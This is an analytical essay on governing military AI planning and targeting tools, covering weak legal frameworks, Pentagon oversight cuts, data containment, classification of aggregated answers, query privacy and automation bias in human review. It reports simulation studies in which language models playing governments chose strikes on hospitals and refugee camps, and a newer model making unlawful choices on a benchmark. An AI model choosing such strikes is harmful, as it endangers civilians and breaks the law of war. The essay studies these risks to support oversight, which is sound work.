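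The European Union's AI Act binds companies and public bodies, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The reasons given in its preamble are that national security remains a matter for member states and that international law is the better framework for military AI. A company that also sells its planning software to civilian customers in the EU must still follow the act for those sales.

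| Text | Binding? | Ranking the crossings | Nominating the farmhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC recommendations | No | Little effect unless civilians are nearby | Staff should have the time and knowledge to reject the nomination |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Testing and staff training | The same, plus senior oversight |
| Global Commission report, 2025 | No | Requirements built in from the first design | The same, with more at stake |
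| REAIM text, 2026 | No; the US did not endorse it | Risk assessment and testing | A human remains responsible |
| UN Resolution 79/239 | No | Existing law applies, but has little bearing | The law of war applies in full |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but with a military exclusion | Excluded | Excluded |

The texts that cover decision-support tools in most detail are therefore voluntary. National rules can fill some of the gap. In 2024, Britain's defense ministry issued JSP 936, a directive that covers AI across its armed forces, so it would apply to planning tools as well as weapons. But the ministry wrote the directive for itself and can change it without a vote in Parliament.

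### Oversight inside the Pentagon

The opposing case relies on the Pentagon to check its own tools. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions and is independent of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), its authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. That is nearly six programs per civilian post, up from about two, though military staff also work there.

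GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office does not oversee many fast-track programs. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one accelerated route. Staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

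A second office, the Responsible AI Division, is supposed to help the whole Department apply its AI principles. It had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

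The division's parent office has also moved down the hierarchy. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the Department placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The office's reviewers now work under an official whose main job is to develop new technology.

For the same audit, GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the Department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems once they were fielded. The sample was small, at ten projects out of 378 reported uses of AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a tool that recognizes command posts well in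 summer may do much worse in snow.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the guidelines were "a memo" rather than a formal instruction. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and define the council's duties, but had not carried them out by October 22, only eight days after publication.

Rules on civilian harm have a firmer legal basis. A December 2023 Pentagon instruction covers how the Department reduces and responds to such harm, and a June 2026 memo still lists it as a reference (Department of Defense, 2026). Congress established the Pentagon's center for civilian protection by law, so Hegseth cannot abolish it with a memo, though he could leave it short of staff. In the farmhouse case, specialists in civilian harm could supply a current list of protected sites and trace mistaken strikes back to the tool that nominated the targets.

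The Pentagon is pressing reviewers to move faster. In September 2026 Hegseth gave lawyers ten days to review counter-drone weapons and exempted non-weapon systems from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the danger of delay and required a signed explanation for every refusal. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment. If the Department applied the same distinction between weapons and other systems in command posts, the farmhouse tool could get the same light review as the crossing tool.

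### What Congress has required

Congress has more power over the Army than the voluntary texts do because it can attach conditions to funding. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, it withheld half of the continued funding for NGC2, according to The Washington Times (2026). To get the rest, the Pentagon had to report the Army's detailed funding plans and show with "high assurance" that the system was secure. These conditions address the access failures described in the September 2025 memo, but not the accuracy of a ranking or a nomination. Defense officials told GAO that more oversight would do more harm than good.

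The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but those reports would not cover a planning tool. The act for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished in October, when The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described a Senate proposal for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The command would have authority over operational tests, so the organization using the systems would also judge them.

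A narrower law would answer most of the objections to outside rules. Congress could withhold money for any tool that nominates targets until an office outside the program has tested it and reported its error rates to the relevant committees, in secret if necessary. The Army would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model. This would not slow decisions in battle or require an enemy's cooperation, though it would delay some fielding and updates. The crossing tool needs less outside control, because the brigade bears most of the risk and can check the road itself. Congress would also have to pay for testers for the farmhouse tool, because the Pentagon's test office already has more programs than its staff can handle.

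## Whether keeping data in the command post keeps it under control

The local commander's claim to control looks strongest when data never leaves the headquarters, but people elsewhere may still be able to use the data or change the tool. Suppose the engineers' survey, the officer's question and the ranking of the river crossings all stay on a server in the next vehicle. A security analyst in another state may still be able to log in and read them, and a supplier may have the right to reuse them to train the next model. Anyone who can replace the model or edit its settings can also change what the tool does with the survey without ever opening it.

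A brigade can therefore have the server in its command post but little control over the data on it. The division's administrators might have the passwords, the contract might permit reuse of the data, and a distant program office might write the updates. A brigade can also have good control over data in a distant data center if it decides who reads the data and the contract forbids other uses.

### What still flows in and out

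The table follows five kinds of information in a brigade that runs its tool on its own hardware.

| Information | What local storage protects | What still flows in or out | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Reports stay available when links fail | Sensor feeds and neighbors' reports come in; the brigade's reports go out | Permitted local users, and anyone who may open the shared copies |
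| Queries | Questions need not cross a radio link or reach a supplier's server | Web searches, if the tool allows them; copies for security monitoring | The user, administrators and security monitors |
| Outputs | The first copy of each answer stays on the server | Staff put answers into orders, briefings and reports | Everyone who receives those documents |
| Logs | The history of questions and answers stays with the unit | Backups, and copies for investigations | Administrators, investigators and records officers |
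| Model updates | The model in use does not change by itself | New weights, patches and settings come in | The supplier, and the officials who test the update |

The U.S. Army's common data baseline moves reports between the field and the cloud, so a brigade that joins it can no longer keep its own reports contained, but it gains access to everyone else's. Some of the incoming reports will be wrong. A drone may mistake a tractor for a launcher, a clerk may mistype a grid reference, or an enemy may plant a false report. Storing reports locally does not correct these errors. The staff can limit the damage by recording where each report came from and checking important ones against an independent source.

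Queries reveal what a staff intends to do. If officers ask eleven questions about the central crossing after midnight and none about the other two, anyone who sees those questions can guess where the brigade will cross, even without seeing the survey or the answers.

Some tools also generate their own search queries. On USAi, the US government's AI platform for civilian agencies, the chat tool turns a user's prompt into search queries when web search is on. The platform records these queries, along with the user's location and times of access. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, offers "secure web grounding", which presumably works in a similar way. A local tool with a search function could send part of the river question off the server, so a commander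 who wants to keep data there has to turn that function off.

AI outputs leave the command post when staff include them in documents for other units, such as operations orders. In May 2026 the Defense Department told Congress that nine writers at XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce an exercise operations order in six weeks. A much larger staff normally needs six to nine months, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Under the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), users should label any document that contains AI output. Readers can learn from the label that a tool contributed, but not which reports it drew on.

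A software update can add functions as well as fix problems. MeriTalk reports a civilian example from Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent. Human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI assistant. Their employer had approved the app but not the assistant. A planning application could also gain new functions this way, so whoever inspects an update should check what the software can now do with the brigade's data.

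### When an answer reveals more than its sources

An answer can be more sensitive than any of the data used to produce it. MeriTalk reports that Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagined an AI system with access to properly protected maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data. A user asks it which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. "No single document contained that assessment," Lee said. Lee sells security software and his case is hypothetical, but simple arithmetic supports his point.

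A hypothetical division has four battalions of 30 trucks each. Maintenance clerks can see how many trucks are waiting for a part, supply clerks can see when the parts will arrive, and movement planners can see when each battalion leaves. Each group can open only its own table. This example assumes that mechanics fit every part on the day it arrives.

| Battalion | Maintenance: trucks waiting for a part | Supply: parts arrive | Deployment: battalion leaves | What the tool can infer |
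|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | Day 10 | Day 40 | Leaves with all 30 trucks |
| 2nd | 14 | Day 55 | Day 20 | Leaves with 16 trucks and stays short for 35 days |
| 3rd | 12 | Day 15 | Day 45 | Leaves with all 30 trucks |
| 4th | 11 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Leaves with 19 trucks and stays short for 30 days |

An enemy with only the maintenance table would see little difference between the 2nd and 3rd Battalions, but with the last column, they would know that the 2nd is weakest between days 20 and 55.

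A staff officer could always have made this list by hand, and commanders need such lists. A tool makes the list quickly enough to cover every unit in an army, and may also produce it for someone who did not ask for it. For example, an officer who asks where to send twenty spare trucks would get much the same list.

Access rules help if the tool applies the permissions of the person asking. A maintenance clerk's answer would then draw only on the maintenance table. If the tool instead reads all three tables through its own account, it could give the clerk the whole list. Even with good rules, an officer allowed to read all three tables will get the list, and somebody then has to decide how to label it.

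### Why the highest label can be too low

When a tool combines allies' documents, its answer should carry at least the highest classification among them. This stops the tool from copying a secret into an unclassified answer, but the classification can still be too low if combining the documents reveals a secret that none of them contains.

For example, the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010) normally classified one battalion's readiness report as Confidential, the lowest of the three classification levels, but classified a report covering more than one battalion as Secret. A tool that merged two battalions' Confidential reports and kept the highest label would mark the result Confidential, which is one level too low. The Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022) has replaced that edition, so the thresholds may have changed.

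The 2010 thresholds did not apply to data from other systems, such as ordinary maintenance records. So all three tables in the truck example could be unclassified, and under the highest-label rule the list of weak battalions would be too.

Software could enforce a threshold by counting the battalions in an answer, but it has no authority to decide whether a combination of unclassified items is classified. Under the U.S. Army's *AR 380–5* (2022), which governs classified information, such a combination can become classified if it reveals something new and sensitive. Only an official with the power to classify information for the first time may decide this, and the decision needs a written explanation. A brigade is unlikely to have such an official on the night shift.

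Marking everything Secret is a poor solution because it might keep the list from the clerk who has to find the missing parts. Under the same regulation, an official who still has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. It would be better to decide in advance, as the Army already does with classification guides that specify the level for particular kinds of information. A guide could make any comparison of two or more battalions' readiness Secret, and the tool could hold such an answer until an officer confirms the label.

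If a tool on an unclassified network produces classified information, copies may already be in the log and the user's chat history by the time the output is correctly labeled. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) asks users to consider the cumulative effect of the data they enter. That advice is sensible for uploading documents, but a user cannot judge an inference before the tool has made it.

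### Who may read a staff's queries

Military users of unclassified AI tools have little privacy from the government. Everyone who logged in to NIPRGPT accepted that the government could monitor, search and seize anything on the system and use it for any authorized purpose. The Department of the Air Force listed the Defense Information Systems Agency, support engineers, developers, the authorizing official and security managers among those who monitored the system's security or were responsible for it. It also told users that their uploaded documents were private unless shared, which can only mean private from other users.

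The Army's 2024 guidance likewise gives users no expectation of privacy in what they type. Not all users know this. A reservist told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil users should know their queries may not be private, and several other personnel wanted better answers about this.

The government has the right to read queries, but who within it should read them is a separate question. A commander has good reason to see the questions behind a recommendation, since a ranking of crossings means little without them. But if the brigade or division commander read every question as officers typed it, officers would be less likely to ask awkward ones.

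Higher headquarters also needs to see queries to find faults that recur across brigades, but that can usually wait until the operation is over. Security monitors need information during the operation, but they can start with the user's name, the time and the number of documents opened. They could read the text of a query only after an alert, and record that they had read it. A supplier has the weakest claim to see queries. It may need an example of a bad answer to fix a fault, but the staff can send one with the place names removed.

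Some queries need protection even from colleagues. In *Large Language Models*, an article for Air Force lawyers, DeLaCerda points out that a system approved for sensitive data may not keep that data confidential. Prosecutors and defense lawyers in the same service might use the same system, and if it trains on their questions, information from one side's questions could appear in the other side's answers. A brigade's legal adviser who asks a tool whether a strike on the farmhouse would be lawful has a similar problem if the operations staff can search the tool's query history.

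The public may also have a right to see some queries. According to the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), prompts and AI-generated content that qualify as public records fall under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts properly classified information, so most of what staff at a field headquarters type in wartime would not be released.

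### Retention, reuse and supplier access

When a supplier hosts or remotely supports a tool, the contract must specify how long the company keeps queries, whether it may train on them and which of its employees may see them. GenAI.mil keeps users' chat histories, and by May 2026 it had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine.

OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays within the government's environment and "is not used to train or improve OpenAI's public or commercial models". Breaking Defense (2026), which quotes the promise, notes that Pentagon security officials worried early on about commercial AI tools that store prompts and train on them. Because the promise covers only public and commercial models, OpenAI or the Department could train a separate military model on the same queries without breaking it. Nothing public suggests that either has done so, but a contract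 should cover every model.

Under the Army's 2024 guidance, a command that wants to use government data to build or retrain a tool on a commercial network should first get approval from the Army's chief information officer. The command should submit a plan that states which data it will use and how it will process and protect that data. On the Defense Department's own network, an authorizing official must approve the tool before anyone uses government data to build or retrain it. The guidance is addressed to Army organizations, so the Army has to put equivalent terms in its contracts if it wants to hold suppliers to them.

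In 2025 the Army was changing its service-level agreements, which define what a supplier must deliver. Palantir, SAP, Salesforce and other companies had been adding generative AI to software that the Army already used, each in its own way. Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* that his staff were working with vendors and contract officials to keep Army data secure and turn on the proper safeguards. "I'm sure we're going to miss some things," he added. He did not give the new terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they limit how long suppliers keep Army data, forbid training AI on it or restrict which supplier employees can see it.

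A company's terms or owner can also change after the Army has signed up, and both possibilities worry the lawyers whose views DeLaCerda summarizes. The terms are hard to enforce, too. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed its usage policy on a sealed network, and when a supplier runs the servers, the Army cannot easily confirm that the company deleted last month's queries.

### Which claims outsiders have checked

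Few claims that a tool keeps data contained are backed by public test results. The Department of the Air Force reported that NIPRGPT had undergone independent security assessments and extensive tests by a certified Defense Department red team, a group that imitates an attacker, but it published no detailed results. The Army had blocked the same tool three months earlier, and Garciga told Breaking Defense that the "security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable". Despite the official testing, the two services evidently disagreed about whether the tool was secure enough.

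Preparing models for GenAI.mil requires security testing involving the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency, according to a former defense official cited by Military Times. These tests could show whether data can leave the government's servers. The promise not to train on the data rests on OpenAI's own statement, although the company would find that promise hard to break if the servers keep the data isolated.

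Anthropic says it cannot see queries to Claude Gov. The government did not rebut this in court, which gives it better support than a claim made only in a press release. Inspection by a skeptical customer is stronger evidence still. In the 2025 memo on NGC2, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025), an Army official wrote that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

None of these checks covered a sealed server in a field headquarters, where containment matters most. GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend its models for combat. An army could test a field server by recording all its outgoing traffic during an exercise. It could also plant a few marked documents on the server and search other headquarters' systems for them a month later.

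### Loss or capture of the hardware

If an AI tool runs on a server in the command post, an enemy who overruns the post may capture its data. The server holds the brigade's orders, a retrieval index with passages copied from them, the logs and the model weights. A laptop that only connects to a cloud service can hold much less, and a distant administrator can close its account. An administrator cannot reach a captured server once its link is down. Armies have published little about losing AI hardware.

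Losing the log could do the most damage, because an enemy could learn from it what worried the staff and when. Losing the weights matters less if the model is already public. If the army trained the model further on its own records, an enemy might recover some of that material. The enemy could also give the captured tool a new river-crossing problem and see which crossing it recommends.

Encryption protects a disk when the server is off. A running server normally keeps the key in memory, so the staff should erase the key and shut the machine down before they leave. Erasing the key takes seconds and makes the disk unreadable if nobody has left a copy of the key nearby. Tablets pose a similar but smaller risk, because soldiers using NGC2 now log in once, and a tablet left in a damaged vehicle might still be logged in. Axios reports that layered security controls keep running in the background,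 and the risk depends largely on how quickly they lock a lost device.

Erasing the key also destroys evidence. If the brigade shelled the farmhouse an hour before the enemy arrived, the log may be the only full record of what the tool recommended, which reports it used and who accepted the nomination. The Army's 2025 records memo requires system owners to secure user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, and keep them as official records. An emergency wipe can still be lawful, because US law lets an agency head authorize the destruction of records abroad when an attack appears imminent.

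Ordinary deletion can remove the same evidence without any emergency. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, is narrower than the Army's memo. Under it, a saved query is likely to be a federal record if staff circulate it or use it for official business, but an answer that nobody acts on probably is not. Agencies may destroy some records once they have used them to create a later record. A staff could arguably delete the ranking of the crossings after writing the order, leaving investigators with the order but not the advice behind it.

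The safest course is to copy the log elsewhere before there is any danger. If the server sends an encrypted copy to the division every hour, the brigade loses at most the last hour of entries, though investigators may want those entries. Each transmission also gives the enemy a signal to detect. When the link is too slow for a full copy, the server can send a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the log. The fingerprint can help show that a recovered log is genuine, but nobody can rebuild a lost log from it. Once the division holds a copy of the log, the brigade's queries are also stored outside the command post, and the division needs rules about who may open them.

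A commander could also wipe a server to hide a mistake, then blame the wipe on the enemy's advance. An army could make this harder by requiring two officers to confirm a wipe and by having the server send a short message with their names and the time before wiping anything.

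## Whether staff who approve AI outputs are making the decision

Army leaders usually answer concerns about AI tools by saying that a human still decides. According to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026), retired Lieutenant General Neil Thurgood said at a symposium in Honolulu in May 2026 that AI "is not designed to replace the commander" but to help commanders make better and quicker decisions. Major General Denise McPhail, who runs the Army's network command, added that soldiers must not rely on AI too much. But an officer who presses the button to accept a farmhouse as a target may have judged the target, or may only have passed on the tool's output.

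### What a real review takes

An officer reviewing the farmhouse needs time to watch the drone video, look for signs that a family lives there and check the location against the no-strike list. US policy on human judgment sets no minimum review time, so how long each nomination gets may depend on how many there are.

The officer also needs information that did not come from the tool. If the screen shows only a cropped image with a box around the farmhouse and a score of 92 percent, the officer can do little but trust the score. The full video, or a radio intercept that the tool did not use, could give the officer a reason to disagree. To use that evidence, the officer needs to know something about both the subject and the tool, such as which antennas a command post needs and whether the tool performs worse in snow.

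Finally, the officer has to be free to refuse. Software can discourage refusal by requiring a single click to approve but a written explanation to reject. A commander can also discourage it by asking every morning why fewer targets were approved. The screen should also let the officer answer that the evidence is insufficient, since a plain yes or no forces a guess in doubtful cases.

Having time to review an output does not guarantee that staff will really review it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the Georgetown research center CSET, describes how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 British postmasters. Officials had years to notice the problem, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong.

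### Ninety seconds per recommendation

Suppose a targeting tool makes 120 recommendations an hour and three officers share the work. Each officer gets 40, which leaves 90 seconds for each recommendation if nobody takes a break. If 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong, 12 wrong ones arrive every hour. If the officers catch half of those, six get through, or 72 in a 12-hour shift. The numbers are invented, but the same formula works for any headquarters:

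errors passed = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

| Case | Wrong per hour | Share missed | Errors passed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Six officers instead of three, who catch more | 12 | 25% | 3 |
| Better tool, equally careful officers | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Better tool, less careful officers | 6 | 75% | 4.5 |
| Twice as many recommendations, same three officers | 24 | 67% | 16 |

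Officers can realistically become less careful when they use a better tool. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 research review which found that people accept more bad advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. A better tool therefore still helps, but by less than one would expect from its error rate alone.

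Hourly averages also understate the peak workload. If 30 recommendations arrive in five minutes, each of the three officers has 30 seconds per recommendation. Giving every recommendation five minutes would take ten officers, which a brigade is unlikely to have on a night shift. The commander could instead limit the tool to 36 recommendations an hour, the most that three officers can review at that pace.

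Under a limit, the tool holds back some recommendations that would have been right. Careful reviewers also reject some sound recommendations by mistake. If they reject 10 percent of the 108 sound recommendations each hour, about 11 real targets escape, and one of those targets may be directing artillery at the river crossing.

### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. It is the opposite of automation bias, and both can occur in the same headquarters.

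Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested some 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

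People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That is plausible, but the measure counts every change of answer, including from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them. The evidence about experts is also thin, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. For a command post, the most useful warning is about staff who have used a chatbot for a few weeks and think they understand it.

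In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier 2022 survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians.

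Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets, and they scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The estimate adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but not for all the other differences between cadets and students tested in another country three years earlier.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, almost exactly the number expected if the study counted every easy round with AI advice, even those where the cadet and the AI gave the same answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Similarly, a cadet who had already made the same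 mistake as the AI would not count as misled.

At the cadets' rate, only one of the 12 wrong recommendations in the worked example would get through each hour. A real headquarters should expect more, because the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves and had to answer before they heard the advice. They also did only ten rounds, while the three officers in the example each review 40 recommendations an hour all night.

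In the experiment closest to the farmhouse case, however, researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting tool and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found strong evidence of aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high civilian harm. This suggests that soldiers become more cautious when a mistake would be worst, which is somewhat reassuring. But participants in an experiment can refuse a strike without risking enemy fire. Rejecting more strikes also doesn't mean that an officer is better at identifying the wrong ones. An officer who rejected a third of all nominations at random would still approve two-thirds of the wrong ones.

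*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey recorded what officers said they would trust, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they accept on duty.

### Patriot and Aegis

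The American armed forces have decades of experience with this problem from two air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both have a mode in which they fire unless a human stops them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services operated them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each radar contact, and its manuals warned that the identification equipment could fail.

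During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. They shot down the second aircraft after the Army had introduced new measures to put humans firmly in control. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed a target that the software had misidentified. A later Pentagon review criticized Patriot's displays, software and operating rules, and critics said training had relied on "rote drills". Breaking Defense reports that John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

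The opposite failure occurred with Aegis in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people aboard. The crew had been trained to doubt the system. Aegis correctly displayed a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one.

This comparison covers only a few accidents in different wars, so it cannot show which service had the safer approach. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, examines both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot cases and offers a rival explanation, blaming such accidents largely on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time, an error no operator could have caught by looking more carefully at the screen. Specialists knew about the fault and had written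 a patch, but did not hurry it to the field because they assumed that crews would restart the computer.

Patriot crews also faced a problem that applies directly to command posts. When real threats are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If the software had mistaken just one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms along with the nine real ones, so 82 percent of its alarms would have been false. The same problem arises when a tool searches a countryside with thousands of farm buildings and a handful of enemy command posts. The share of its nominations that are wrong could be much higher than the assumed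 10 percent.

Planning staff have minutes or hours to decide, while a missile crew has seconds, so the accident record is weak evidence of how often planning staff would make the same mistakes. The accidents are still relevant to planning staff because the default setting and the training shaped the crews' decisions before any target appeared.

### Targeting with about twenty people

About 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines sensor data and helps identify targets, to do work that had required more than 2,000 people in a targeting cell during the Iraq war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this comparison from a 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco. They give no error rate for either group, so the comparison doesn't show whether the targets were equally good.

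Most of the 2,000 were support staff rather than reviewers, and software can do much of their work faster. But people who plot positions and telephone other units sometimes notice that a report makes no sense. An army that removes them loses those informal checks, and the remaining 20 have to make up for the loss. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that tools that lighten mental work also encourage people to hand over their judgment.

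During the US war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. The public figures do not show whether faster delivery gave commanders more time to think about each target or brought them more targets than they could think about.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they reviewed each name for about 20 seconds, although they knew the system was wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. At that pace one officer could approve about 180 names an hour, including about 18 wrong ones. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking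 intelligence.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin consider the reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They rely on later reporting by *The Washington Post* and say the use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Even if they are right, the case is troubling, because commanders made the most important decision, which confidence levels to accept, before any officer looked at a name.

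Suppose a tool scores a thousand buildings for how much each resembles a command post, and nominates those that reach a confidence threshold. With the threshold at 90, it nominates 40 buildings, of which two are wrong. With the threshold at 70, it nominates 100, of which 20 are wrong. The officer who reviews each building may never see the threshold. Whoever lowered it has increased the number of wrong nominations tenfold without approving any strikes. The commander should therefore set the threshold personally, and reviewers should know what it is.

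Accounts of recent exercises describe what the tools can do but not how well people check them. In April 2026, I Corps simulated a battle across the South China Sea with units in Australia and five American states, but the published account quotes generals and gives no results. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* (2026) describes an intelligence battalion whose maintenance chief built tools in Maven to summarize the state of its people and equipment. Officers there say the tools save them monotonous work, which is believable, but an error in an equipment list is much easier to correct than a mistaken strike.

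Officers who accept 98 percent of an AI tool's recommendations may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking its outputs, and the approval rate alone does little to show which. An army could measure how well staff check recommendations by planting false ones in an exercise and counting how many the staff reject.

### Which mistakes a reviewer should expect

Reviewers with 90 seconds should focus on the tool's weakest areas. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, averaging 95.4 percent. The models were more reliable at spotting facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or applying the rules on civilian harm when the facts were uncertain. Even strong models scored lower on moral reasoning and the treatment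 of detainees. *ARMOR 2025* does not report separate scores for spotting facts and weighing values, so the size of the gap is unclear.

In the farmhouse case, this suggests that a model may correctly report antennas on the roof but misjudge whether the expected harm to the family is excessive. The reviewer should give that judgment more attention than the report of antennas. However, each question had three options and one correct answer, which is much more clear-cut than interpreting a drone video. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families also drafted the questions used to test models from those families, though people checked the questions against the source documents.

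Longer simulations produced more alarming behavior. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played six rival governments in a 14-turn air war, with 30 simulations per model. Each turn, every government chose three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
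|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

No lawful targeting staff could accept even the lowest of these figures, but they are all far below the roughly 42 civilian strikes per simulation that random choices would have produced. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, because half of them were strikes of some kind. The study has no human players for comparison, and a model playing a government has a different job from one advising a brigade.

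The most useful finding for reviewers is that expected civilian deaths per strike rose. Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target (such as a bridge or power station) a rough number of expected civilian deaths based on past attacks. The average per strike was 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. An officer who approves one step at a time might compare each proposal only with the previous one and miss the trend. Someone should periodically review the whole sequence, preferably a person who did not approve the earlier steps.

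Neither test includes a model released in 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's best models perform. In another test, WARBENCH, the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 still made some unlawful choices. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer cannot yet assume they make none.

### Remedies in the software and the staff

Armies can make review easier by showing the sources behind an answer. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion to the tool and led people to judge its advice more thoughtfully. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a medical test, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, which stayed about nine percentage points below normal even with explanations. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that favors designs that push users to verify answers independently. A link to the full drone video would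 therefore probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph on why the tool chose the farmhouse.

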